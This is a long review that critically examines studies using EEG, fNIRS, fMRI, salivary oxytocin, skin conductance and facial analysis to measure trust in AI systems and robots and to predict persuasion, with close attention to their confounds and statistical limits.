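Surprise at an error can precede a loss of trust, but the two are different. A driver may be startled when a navigation system that has been right for years directs her to a closed road, and still follow its directions the next morning. In the study, the waves were largest for the algorithms that people trusted most, so an employer who took a large wave as a sign of distrust would be wrong about those algorithms. The participants also only watched, without taking advice or risking anything, and de Visser and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the wave predicts what people do next.

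Other studies do not settle the matter. Hopko and Mehta describe the correlation between the positive wave and trust as negative, although the original paper reports a positive one. No scalp position appears in every study in their table of EEG research.

Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) modified the design for *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Their 24 participants, all employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, watched simulated machine-learning models identify the letters S and H. The models' errors produced the positive wave but no distinct negative one, and the positive wave was no larger for errors by a 90% reliable model than for errors by a 60% reliable one. A later positive wave, at least half a second after the model's answer, did depend on reliability. In one of the four conditions, this later wave was smaller in people who reported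 more trust, the opposite of what de Visser and colleagues found for the earlier wave.

One result of the new study also counts against the surprise explanation. Some models were better at one letter than at the other, so an error on the better letter should have been more surprising. The waves did not differ between errors on the two letters, even among participants told about the bias. People may have kept track only of the model's overall record, or there may have been too few errors on the better letter to detect a difference. Stites and colleagues state that no EEG component is specific to trust in automation.

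### A dispute about disagreement with an AI

Anyone can see which way an arrow points, but people usually ask for advice when they don't know the answer. Roeder's *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias* used a harder task. In it, 34 people each judged 560 faces as real or AI-generated while their EEG was recorded. About a third of a second after each judgment, a robot icon appeared whose colour showed an AI's verdict. After every 28 faces, participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100%.

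The researchers told participants that the AI judged each face independently. In fact the program agreed with the participant on 75% of faces and disagreed on a random 25%, whatever the face was. Roeder's team reports three main findings:

- **Disagreement.** When the AI disagreed, a negative wave appeared after about 0.3 seconds, followed by positive waves at about 0.5 and 0.7 seconds.
- **The participant's own judgment.** Before the key press, a positive wave was larger for faces that participants went on to call fake. The team interprets it as the brain accumulating evidence.
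- **Changes in perceived reliability.** Brain activity varied with changes in the reliability ratings, but only before the key press, when participants had not yet seen the AI's verdict on that face.

The team describes the response to disagreement as a reaction to violated trust. The team also suggests that the activity before the key press reflects people's confidence in their own judgment, which then affects how reliable they think the AI is. But nobody asked participants how confident they were.

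The journal *eLife* published the paper with three anonymous reviews. One reviewer objected that the AI's answer could not influence the participant's decision, which came first and was final, so the experiment measured the effect of a mismatch between two separate judgments rather than cooperation. Another pointed out that the disagreements contained no information, because the program had generated them at random. Participants were also right only about 50% of the time, as they would be by guessing. The third reviewer noted that the study had no comparison with a source other than an AI, and doubted that a coloured icon amounted to advice.

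A short calculation supports the second reviewer. If participants are right half the time and the AI agrees with them on a random 75% of faces, the AI is right on 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 50% of faces. Because the AI performed at chance throughout, the study cannot show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated.

In a provisional reply, Roeder's team agreed that the disagreements gave no information about the faces, but argued that it matters more whether participants took the task seriously and believed in the AI. The team promised to report post-experiment interviews, a questionnaire about trust in AI and further analysis of response times, and to word its conclusions more carefully.

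The interviews could resolve the doubt about belief, but not the other objections. The reply concedes that the task resembles an "oddball" experiment, in which a rare event interrupts a series of common ones. Rare events typically produce a positive wave much like the ones here, and the AI disagreed on only one face in four. To test this explanation, the researchers could make disagreement as common as agreement and see whether the wave shrinks.

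The team defended leaving out a human comparison by citing earlier EEG studies that found similar responses to human and machine performers. If those findings apply here, the waves are a general response to another party's answers rather than one specific to trust in AI. The activity before the key press is more interesting because surprise at the AI's verdict cannot explain it. But the researchers had expected the ratings to correlate with the response to the verdict, so this result is exploratory and needs replication.

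### Trust in a music recommender

Trust can also affect judgments that have no right answer, such as whether a song is good. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three simulated recommenders that were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Participants had rated songs about three months earlier, so the researchers knew which ones each person liked. Before each ten-second clip, a message said whether the participant would like or dislike the song. The researchers recorded EEG and pupil size from 30 people and analysed the data of 28.

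Participants rated the song each time and their trust in the system after every tenth song. From the first ratings onwards, they trusted more accurate systems more. On a nine-point scale, a "dislike" message lowered the rating of a song they had liked by 0.78 on average, and a "like" message raised the rating of a song they had disliked by 0.55. There is weaker evidence that trust strengthened the messages' influence. The main analysis found no effect of accuracy on it, but after adjusting for each song's rating under the 50% system, "dislike" messages lowered ratings by 0.26 points more under the 80% system than under the 20% one.

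The EEG recordings measured theta power, the strength of slow rhythms at 4 to 8 cycles a second, over the front of the head. Theta was lowest for the 80% system and highest for the 50% system, although people trusted the 20% system least. Using theta as a measure of distrust would therefore have ranked the two poorer systems in the wrong order, though the difference in theta between them was not significant. Cheung and colleagues relate theta to mental control under uncertainty, which fits the result better because the 50% system's messages were no better than a coin toss.

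The researchers also estimated how much each participant expected to enjoy the next song, using a standard model of learning:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (song rating − old expectation)

Suppose someone expects to rate a song 5, sees a "like" message and then rates the song 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation attached to "like" messages drops to 5 + 0.2 × (2 − 5) = 4.4. (The study's model also let the learning rate change.) For the 20% system, the estimated expectations reversed, so that a "dislike" message predicted a better song. Cheung and colleagues take this as evidence that participants learned the reversal without being told. But under this system most "dislike" messages preceded songs that people liked, so the equation would produce a reversal from those ratings whatever participants expected. To test whether participants learned it, researchers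 would need to ask them what they expected before the music started.

### What brain data add to behaviour

The paper's title refers to inferring trust, but its models do not predict the trust ratings from brain activity. One set of models estimates how brain activity and pupil size vary with the system's accuracy. Another uses brain activity or pupil size to predict song ratings, expected enjoyment and errors in that expectation. Cheung and colleagues explain that they pooled the data from all participants and did not build a decoder that classifies trust from moment to moment. They did not test the models on new people. The "out-of-sample fit" mentioned in the paper is a formula's estimate, from the same data, of how well a model would generalise.

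In the experiment, answers to a single question asked after every ten songs distinguished all three recommenders, while theta power distinguished only the most accurate one from the other two. The EEG was therefore a less informative measure of trust than the question, though it may help to explain how people deal with an unreliable system.

*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* describes a decoder that used EEG to predict changes in trust that participants reported while working in a simulated human-robot team. Measures of coordination between brain regions predicted these changes better than the strength of the signal in each region. But such a decoder is trained to predict what people say about their trust, so any weaknesses in those reports affect its predictions too.

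A decoder may also learn something that accompanies trust. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that earlier research has linked the same EEG rhythms to mental workload and to confidence in decisions. If an unreliable robot makes the task harder, the decoder could succeed by detecting the extra workload.

A trust decoder should be compared with a good prediction from behaviour alone. In an invented example, a program that knows the machine's recent errors and the user's recent choices predicts 80% of the user's next decisions. If adding EEG raises this to 81%, the brain data has added almost nothing, even though an EEG decoder that predicts 75% by itself might sound impressive. Brain data would be most valuable where behaviour is missing, for instance when a pilot monitors an autopilot for an hour without touching the controls.

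### Brain structure and trust as a trait

The experiments so far treat trust as a state that changes with experience. Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, treated it as a lasting trait and compared it with brain anatomy. They scanned 90 young men in China. The men did no task in the scanner, because the study measured the density of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies.

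The men answered questions about their trust in other people, in AI generally, and in eight products (Siri, Alexa, a self-driving car, the robot Pepper and four human-like androids). Those who trusted other people more did not trust AI more. This questionnaire result is better evidence than the scans that the two kinds of trust are separate, although it may not extend to women, older people or users of today's chatbots.

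The researchers reduced the brain images to four patterns of grey matter. One was related to trust in humans and accounted for about 6% of the differences between people. Men who trusted others more had less grey matter in the thalamus, the striatum and part of the frontal lobe. No pattern was significantly related to trust in AI. Montag and colleagues suggest that trust in humans "might be 'hardwired'" into the brain's structure.

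The evidence for that suggestion is thin. Four patterns and five questionnaire scores make 20 possible relationships, so about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and one did. Even if the relationship is real, a single scan cannot show whether anatomy shaped trust or experience shaped both. The lack of a significant relationship for AI is just as hard to interpret. With 90 people, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant, which is larger than any that Marek and colleagues could replicate. A significant result for humans and a non-significant one for AI also do not show that the two relationships differ, which would need a direct comparison.

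### Separating trust from surprise, effort and confidence

In the studies of machine errors, trust and surprise rose together because the more reliable machines were both more trusted and less often wrong. An experiment could separate them with four luggage advisers:

| Adviser | Trust | Surprise at an error |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, errors at random | High | High |
| Right 60% of the time, errors at random | Low | Low |
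| Right 90% of the time, and known to fail only on ceramic knives | High | Low |
| Right 90% of the time, errors at random, but its maker earns a fee for every search | Low | High |

If a brain response tracks surprise, it should be large for errors by the adviser with the fee and small for errors on ceramic knives. If it tracks trust, the reverse should be true. The researchers would have to check with ratings that each description had its intended effect, because the information about bias that Stites and colleagues gave did not change trust, and the stories about programmers that de Visser and colleagues used affected ratings only at first. The ratings should also cover motives, because a person can believe that the adviser detects knives well and still suspect its recommendations.

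Studies need a separate control for effort, because people may look longer at a bag when they distrust the adviser. Researchers could show people easy and hard bags without advice to learn how the signal changes with difficulty alone, and record how long they take to decide.

Confidence is harder to separate from trust. Someone who sees the AI contradict them may think "it's wrong", which suggests distrust, or "I'm wrong", which suggests trust, and either thought could follow the same brain wave. Participants should therefore answer first, state how confident they are, see the advice, and then be able to change their answer with money at stake. Whether they switch would show how much weight they gave the advice, and their initial confidence would show how much of that weight came from self-doubt.

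The brain signal then has to predict the next choice better than the adviser's record and the participant's ratings, confidence and response times combined. Researchers would have to test this on people whose data they had not used to build the model, and preferably with a different kind of machine.

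## Can hormones and bodily signals measure trust in robots and AI?

Saliva tests and skin sensors let researchers study people who sit across a table from a machine instead of lying in a scanner. A prominent recent study, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2026, combined a forehead sensor with hormone samples, questionnaires and a record of people's decisions. One university announced that a robot's mistakes had felt like betrayal to people. Frank Krueger and Ewart de Visser, who had worked on the luggage and EEG experiments, were on the team.

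### Fifty men and two versions of Pepper

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied 50 men who talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening, and the other half met one that kept still. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

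Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives the fullest account of the sessions, which lasted about two and a half hours and included three interactions with Pepper. Each interaction began with four minutes of chat about subjects such as travel, music or superpowers. The participant then imagined being stranded on an island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one of the other two. Next he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. In the first two interactions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically and asked the participant to repeat himself.

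The fNIRS sensor on the forehead recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex throughout. The researchers collected saliva three times to measure oxytocin, and asked the men about trust and rapport after each interaction. They used video to count how often each man changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

| Measure | When the expressive robot erred | When the still robot erred |
|---|---|---|
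| Trust questionnaire | Fell | Fell |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Oxytocin in saliva | Rose | Rose |
| Prefrontal activity | Rose | No such rise |
| Link between higher oxytocin and lower trust | Present | No reliable link |
| Link between lower trust and less influence | Present | No reliable link |

The robot's average influence score dropped from 0.25 to 0.10, according to *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, a summary on the trade website Humanoid Guide. Trust, influence and oxytocin all moved in the same direction with both versions of the robot. Participants' prefrontal activity and the relationships among the measures differed between the versions, but the researchers call the evidence for those differences exploratory.

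### What the design can separate

Drexel University describes the two groups but not how the researchers assigned the men to them. If the assignment was random, the robot's expressiveness would have caused any reliable difference between the groups, but it would be unclear whether its eye contact, gestures or murmuring was responsible.

The comparison between good and bad behaviour is less secure. Each man served as his own control, but in the sequence Drexel describes, the errors always came last. By then he had been in the laboratory for a long time, had done both tasks twice and may have been tired of Pepper. Topoglu and colleagues also ran validation analyses in which the order was counterbalanced across participants. According to the abstract, these gave "small, directionally consistent support". Order probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though the remaining effects may be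 modest.

The robot's influence fell, but a simpler explanation than lost trust is that its arguments had got worse. Someone who refuses to swap a fishing net for a mirror after hearing an illogical argument for the mirror is responding sensibly to the argument, and might refuse even if a trusted friend had made it. To measure how the errors affected trust, the researchers would have to make Pepper return to good arguments and see whether people still resisted them.

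Krueger describes a chain in which closer coordination between two prefrontal areas predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence. The whole chain appeared only with the expressive robot, but this is weak evidence that the robots differ. With 25 men in a group, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation between oxytocin and trust were −0.3 for both robots, each group would have about a 30% chance of showing a significant result, and there would be a 42% chance that only one group did.

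The order of events in the chain is also uncertain. The men filled in the trust questionnaire after making their decisions, so a man may have given a low rating because he had just rejected two silly arguments. The validation analyses improved the "temporal separation" between measurements, which would help with this, but they found only small effects.

### From vigilance to betrayal

The abstract concludes that the pattern is "consistent with a context-sensitive vigilance response". According to Drexel's announcement, participants' brains responded to the expressive robot's errors as they would to a person breaking a social norm. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* makes the stronger claim that people "experience something that looks remarkably like a social betrayal".

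"Consistent with" is a weak phrase, since the same data may be consistent with several other explanations. The study's design doesn't support the comparison with a person, because none of the 50 men met a human partner who made the same errors. Betrayal is a stronger claim, because someone who feels betrayed believes that the other party owed him something and let him down. The researchers could have asked about that directly. The trust questionnaire shows that people thought less of the robot, but they would also think less of any unreliable machine.

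The idea of a social violation therefore comes from reverse inference, and the team that ran the experiment has given two accounts of what the dorsolateral activity means. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the upper side of the forehead, as an area that monitors uncertainty and flags broken norms. It describes the medial prefrontal cortex as the area that supports mentalizing, or reasoning about other minds. In Drexel's announcement, however, Ayaz describes both areas as "the regions we rely on to reason about other minds".

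Ayaz and colleagues' description of the errors suggests a third explanation. They report that the errors appeared to surprise people, who then needed extra effort to interpret an uncomfortable exchange. An expressive robot may well cause more surprise and require more effort. If Pepper nods and says "uh-huh" while a man talks about his trip to Lisbon, then replies with something irrelevant, the reply contradicts its earlier signals that it was listening, which the still robot never gave. Working out that mismatch could raise the man's prefrontal activity even if he regards Pepper as a badly made toy.

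The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), reports a second experiment in which people worked through mental and physical tasks with a robot. On the mental tasks, the robot that performed well produced more prefrontal activity, along with more trust and better results. A third experiment, which ran over four consecutive days, confirmed this. Topoglu's explanation is that shared goals make people more engaged with a good partner, whereas conversation makes them watch for errors. That may be true, but a rise in prefrontal activity can then accompany either more trust or less, and an observer would have to know the situation already to interpret it. *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* adds another possible interpretation.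 It describes an fNIRS study whose researchers expected more prefrontal activity when people felt for someone in pain.

The accounts also disagree about whether trust fell more with the expressive robot, a question that needs no brain data. George Mason University reports that trust declined "faster and more dramatically" with that robot. Drexel reports that it dropped sharply for both alike, and Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive. The men rated their trust once after each interaction, and only one interaction contained errors, so the questionnaires could hardly show how fast it fell. The disagreement matters because the team advises designers that charm makes a robot's mistakes more damaging. That advice depends on whether the expressive robot lost more trust than the still one, which a brain signal that appeared in one group can't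 establish.

### Twenty years of oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin became a candidate for measuring trust largely because of one experiment. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray were more willing to trust others with money. Newspapers began calling oxytocin the trust hormone, and many laboratories tried to repeat the result.

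Attempts to replicate the finding that oxytocin spray increases trust mostly failed. In 2015 Gideon Nave and colleagues reviewed six of them and concluded that the spray did not reliably increase trust, as Shou, Yamada and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is oxytocin a trust hormone?*. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Fehr, published a larger replication that also found no general effect, as they summarize in *Oxytocin and Trust*. They did find a hint of an effect among men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier, but only when the players remained anonymous to each other. In *What makes us trust another person?*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues add that nobody understands well enough how, why and when oxytocin works to make accurate predictions.

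A subgroup result found after the main test has failed is unplanned and a poor basis for a conclusion. Researchers could also have divided people in other ways. For instance, Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, proposed that people vary widely in their sensitivity to oxytocin. Declerck's team next tested its own subgroup properly.

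In a study published in *PNAS* in August 2026, researchers randomly gave oxytocin or a placebo to 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire, then had them play an anonymous game. According to AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, two players each received 12 euros, and the first could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to the second. The researchers tripled whatever he sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Men who had taken oxytocin sent about 15% more than men on the placebo. If the placebo group had sent 6 euros on average, that would be an extra 90 cents.

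This is much better evidence than the earlier hint, because the team had preregistered the hypothesis. The working paper, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025), also pooled the new data with the earlier data from 219 low-trusting men and got 16.9%. That figure is less reliable than the 15%, because it includes the sample that suggested the hypothesis, which probably overstates the effect (the winner's curse). The published article has a more modest title, with "men" in place of "humans".

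The mechanism remains unknown. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that the hormone may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. So after 21 years there is good evidence for a moderate effect in suspicious men playing one kind of game. The finding that oxytocin signals vigilance towards an expressive robot is now at roughly the same stage as the trust effect was in 2020. It is an exploratory result in a small group and deserves a preregistered test.

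### Giving a hormone and measuring it

More oxytocin was associated with more trust in the spray experiments and less trust in the Pepper experiment. These results don't contradict each other, because the spray experiments gave people the hormone, while the Pepper experiment measured what their bodies had produced.

Randomly assigning people to receive oxytocin lets researchers test whether it affects trust. If the men given the spray send more money, the cause is either the spray or chance. Measuring oxytocin in saliva doesn't allow that conclusion. Pepper's rudeness might have raised oxytocin, which then lowered trust, but it might equally have annoyed people, and the annoyance might have raised oxytocin and lowered trust separately. To find out whether oxytocin itself makes people wary of a faulty robot, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

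Oxytocin levels in saliva are also only loosely related to levels elsewhere in the body. *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers* (Martins, Gabay and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of giving the hormone. A dose into a vein raised the level in blood but not in saliva. A nasal spray raised the level in saliva, most likely because some of it dripped down from the nose. Before any dose, blood and saliva levels were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10 across 63 pairs. Saliva samples taken from 13 people on four visits had an intraclass correlation of only 0.23, so a single sample is a poor guide to a person's stable traits.

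Tracking changes within a session, as Topoglu and colleagues did, is easier to defend. Martins and colleagues found that blood samples taken 15 minutes apart agreed closely (0.92), and Tabak and colleagues note that salivary oxytocin rises after stimuli known to release the hormone into blood, although nobody knows how it gets into saliva. *Longitudinal tracking of human plasma oxytocin suggests complex responses to moral elevation* cites some evidence that saliva is the better fluid for tracking short-term responses. But three saliva samples in two and a half hours could miss a brief pulse, or catch one unrelated to the robot.

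Shou and colleagues compared oxytocin in the resting saliva of 197 adults with their answers to questionnaires. People with more oxytocin agreed more strongly that one can't be too careful in dealing with others (a correlation of 0.21), but they didn't report more or less trust in people in general. This partly fits the interpretation that a rise in oxytocin reflects vigilance. But the participants answered the questionnaires between 2012 and 2014 and gave saliva in late 2016 or later, which is a long gap for a measurement that varies so much between visits.

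The other study, *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek, 2020), randomly assigned 83 adults either to spend time with PARO, a furry robot seal, or to a control group that never met it. Everyone received painful heat on the forearm. In the PARO group, pain ratings fell, happiness rose and, to the researchers' surprise, oxytocin fell. Oxytocin looks like an indicator of stress, since it fell when people stroked a pleasant robot and rose when an unpleasant one interrupted them. Shou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that social stress releases oxytocin, and López-Arjona, Cerón and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of two immunoassays for oxytocin measurements in human saliva*, used physical effort and induced stress to test their new assays.

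Being interrupted by a robot is stressful even for people who don't see it as a violation of trust. Researchers could separate stress from a response to violated trust by adding a session in which Pepper behaves perfectly but the participant works against a tight time limit. If oxytocin also rises in that session, the rise isn't specific to broken norms. Testing the same saliva for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, would also help.

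### What arousal can mean

Skin conductance is cheaper and faster to measure than hormones, but it is even less clear that it measures trust. It tracks arousal, the body's general state of activation. Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers have used it to detect stress, fear and sudden increases in mental demand. A jump in skin conductance when a health chatbot gives its assessment may therefore come from fear of the diagnosis, the effort of reading it or doubt about the chatbot.

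Arousal also has no fixed relation to trust. Someone who lets a new self-driving car take the motorway exit is trusting it but may be sweating heavily, while someone who ignores a navigation system that has been wrong all week distrusts it but is calm. A trust questionnaire would place these two people at opposite ends of its scale, but skin conductance, if read as a sign of distrust, would rank them in the wrong order.

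Heart rate is also hard to interpret because one branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up and another slows it down, so a faster pulse can mean more activity in the first or less in the second. Heart rate changes with posture, breathing and speech too, so talking to a chatbot can affect it regardless of trust. Researchers often combine heart rate with other signals to recognise emotions. Shamszare and Choudhury cite a system that combined it with EEG, skin conductance and skin temperature and recognised negative emotions with 93–98% accuracy. But negative emotions don't necessarily indicate distrust, since people can be sad or frightened while relying completely on a machine.

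Gaze is more useful in one respect, because it is a behaviour. A factory worker who keeps glancing at a robot arm is checking on it, and one who stops checking has begun to rely on it. That reliance may not reflect trust, since the worker may have stopped looking because another job became urgent. Eye contact is harder to interpret. *Comparison of Human Social Brain Activity During Eye-Contact*, an fNIRS study of people facing a human or a humanoid robot, cites evidence that people feel more engaged with a robot that has looked at them before a task. The study leaves open whether brain activity during eye contact follows such impressions, and engagement is not the same as trust. In the Pepper experiment, the robot that made eye contact was no better at keeping its influence after its errors than the one that didn't.

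Most facial expression software scores each image for a fixed set of expressions, typically happiness, surprise, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and neutral. Trust isn't one of them, so a program has to learn which mixture of these scores goes with trust, but a person reading medical advice on a phone mostly looks neutral.

### Predicting trust from faces and sweat

Shamszare and Choudhury tried to do this with a self-assessment app for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Participants, whose average age was 22, answered the app's questions and saw recommendations from an AI and from a human. A camera filmed their faces while a sensor recorded their skin conductance. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had data from 60 people, of whom 40 had chosen the AI's recommendation and 20 the human's.

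The program used the seven emotion scores, 52 measures of small facial movements and two measures of fast changes in skin conductance. The researchers trained several standard algorithms on these, picked the best one for the facial data and the best one for the skin data, and combined the two. They did this separately for the period six to three seconds before the decision and for the final three seconds. They tested the programs on 12 people, eight of whom had chosen the AI and four the human.

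For the earlier period, the combined program was right about 10 of the 12, which the paper reports as an accuracy of 0.83. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The paper's comparison is a "dummy" program that scored 0.33, or four of the 12, which is what a program would score by answering "human" every time. A better comparison is a program that answers "AI" every time, which would have scored 0.67. A program with that underlying accuracy would get 10 or more of 12 right about 18% of the time.

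Several of the paper's other conclusions depend on one or two people. The program did better in the earlier period than in the later one, which Shamszare and Choudhury take as a sign that trust shows in the body several seconds before a decision. The difference was one person, since the program classified 10 of 12 people correctly in the earlier period (0.83) and nine in the later one (0.75). They also conclude that combining face and skin data substantially improves prediction, but the program had already classified 10 people correctly from the face alone. The improvement appears in a different statistic, the area under the curve. If each person who chose the AI is paired with each person who chose the human, this is the share of pairs in which the program gave the higher score to the right person. With eight people in one group and four in the other, there are 32 pairs. The score rose from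 0.78 to 0.87, or from about 25 pairs to 28. The eight algorithms that the researchers tried on the face data from the earlier period classified between five and 11 of the 12 people correctly.

Even a much larger test would not show what the program had learned to predict. It sorted people by which of two recommendations they preferred. Someone who trusted both but slightly favoured the AI's counted as trusting the AI, and so did someone who trusted neither but thought the AI's was less bad. The paper also does not rule out that the program relied on simpler clues. For example, if the two recommendations appeared in different places on the screen, eye position could have revealed which one a person was reading.

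Shamszare and Choudhury hope that apps will use phone cameras and smartwatches to track people's trust, give more explanation when it seems too high or too low, and perhaps alert a clinician. Such an app would also need a way to judge the advice itself, because trust is too high only when it exceeds what the advice deserves, and measurements from a user's face or fingertip can't show whether the advice was right.

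## Can brain activity show that a message has persuaded someone?

The trust studies so far mostly compared brain and body signals with ratings or choices from the same session. Persuasion researchers have tried a harder test, checking whether brain activity recorded while people watch or read a message predicts what those people do in the following days, or how a large audience responds to the same message. The messages were advertisements, health warnings and funding appeals written by people, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI.

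### Sunscreen and the following week

Falk, Berkman and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting persuasion-induced behavior change from the brain*, used fMRI to record brain responses to persuasive messages about sunscreen. The 20 participants did not use sunscreen every day (Medical Xpress, 2010). The researchers had chosen one area beforehand, part of the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC), and compared its response to the messages with the change in each person's behaviour over the next week. The correlation was 0.49, so people with a stronger response tended to change more.

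The researchers also tested whether the scan could improve on a questionnaire's predictions. In participants whose data were not used to fit the model, MPFC activity explained an average of 23% of the variation in behaviour change beyond what their stated attitudes and intentions explained.

The researchers chose the brain area in advance, which avoided the false positives of a whole-brain search. But 20 people is a small sample for comparing individuals, and the winner's curse may have inflated the correlation of 0.49. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. Even if the true correlation is 0.49, a researcher knowing only whether someone's brain response was above the median could guess whether their behaviour changed more than the median about two times in three.

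The correlation also doesn't show that the messages caused the change. Someone with sensitive skin might listen closely to the messages, but might have bought more sunscreen that week even without them. Asking people about their intentions accounts for some of these differences, but probably not all.

Later work has also linked the MPFC to behaviour change. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* reports that both MPFC activity during health messages and the region's coupling with the ventral striatum were related to what people did afterwards. But MPFC activity is not a general marker of persuasion. *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion* reports that when messages argued against a social norm, attitude change correlated with activity in the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain.

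### Sixteen datasets and 739 messages

Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, looked for patterns that hold across topics. They pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 participants, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding pages, movie trailers and YouTube videos. The team processed all the scans itself instead of combining published results, so differences in how the original laboratories analyzed their data had less influence on the outcome.

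*Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026) describes how a research team measured the effectiveness of messages in two ways. For people in the scanner, the team used their own answers, typically about how much they liked a message or whether they intended to change their behaviour. For larger audiences who were not scanned, it used figures such as click-through rates, donations and view counts.

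| Brain activity during the message | Went with higher ratings from the people scanned | Went with a stronger response from larger audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward areas, such as the nucleus accumbens | Yes | Yes |
| Mentalizing areas, such as the MPFC and temporal poles | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion-related areas (exploratory) | No | Yes |

Emotion-related brain activity in a few dozen people could predict the behaviour of strangers but not those people's own ratings. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, Christin Scholz suggests this is because low-level emotional responses are more universal, and so generalise better from a few brains to a crowd. Another possible explanation is that the scanned people gave ratings, while the crowd clicked, watched or paid. A message may startle someone into clicking without earning a high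 rating.

Messages that evoke emotional brain activity don't always succeed. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* describes an experiment in which smokers saw web banners from a real anti-smoking campaign. Banners that evoked brain patterns more typical of negative emotion had lower click-through rates online.

Mentalizing activity predicted the response of larger audiences even after the researchers had allowed for what the scanned people said about the messages. The extra information is probably slight. The researchers told Dolan that the brain activity they tracked had an average effect size of 0.22 at the population level. If effective and ineffective messages differed by that much, the effective one would produce the stronger brain response in about 56 of 100 random pairs, when guessing would give 50. This corresponds to about 1% of the variation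 in success. Self-reports presumably predict some of that 1% too, which would make the gain over self-reports smaller still. (The 23% in the sunscreen study measured differences between people rather than between messages, so the two figures are not comparable.)

A public health agency choosing among hundreds of advertisements might still benefit from such a small advantage, but it would not help anyone tell whether a particular viewer had been persuaded. The outcomes also don't quite measure persuasion, because liking ratings and view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

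All 16 datasets came from the co-authors' own laboratories, so successful studies may be overrepresented. Most participants lived in Western countries. The strength of the association varied between kinds of message, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

### Predicting an outcome and naming a process

Forecasting a click or a donation from brain activity avoids part of the problem with reverse inference. Researchers only need to count how often strong activity in the medial prefrontal cortex precedes a click, and the forecast works equally well whether that activity reflects reward, attention or thoughts about oneself. To conclude that someone felt rewarded, they would also need to know how selectively the area responds to reward, and they seldom do.

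Without knowing the process, though, researchers can't tell when the forecast will stop working. If an area responded to the smiling faces in a set of successful advertisements, its activity would predict success in that set but not for advertisements without faces. Researchers therefore need to test the forecast on new material as well as new people, as they would a decoder.

The names "reward" and "mentalizing" remain reverse inferences. The mega-analysis counts the MPFC among the mentalizing areas, while *Coherent activity* treats it as part of the brain's system for judging value. Cohen, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, note that its lower part is involved in both mentalizing and reward. The names matter when researchers give advice. Hang-Yee Chan, one of the leaders of the mega-analysis,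 recommends messages that engage reward and mentalizing, which goes beyond what the forecast supports.

Researchers can test that advice by changing the message. Chan points to earlier work in which people who had to consider how a message mattered to someone they knew showed more mentalizing activity and later shared the message. The team wants more experiments in which researchers design messages to engage these systems and then measure whether those messages work better. For now, the team cautions that a scanner "is not a 'mind-reading' tool".

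*Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance* infers persuasion from brain activity. The researchers scanned 37 people with unhealthy diets while they read health advice phrased either as orders ("You must…") or as suggestions. People reported more anger and more counterarguments after the orders, which is reasonable evidence of resistance. Suggestions produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The researchers connect this area with reward and thoughts about oneself, and they interpret the activity as "suggesting greater persuasion". But because the area has several functions, activity there does not show that anyone's opinion or diet changed. The researchers also list the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex among the areas behind resistance, whereas several studies reviewed by Cohen and colleagues found more activity there for more persuasive messages.

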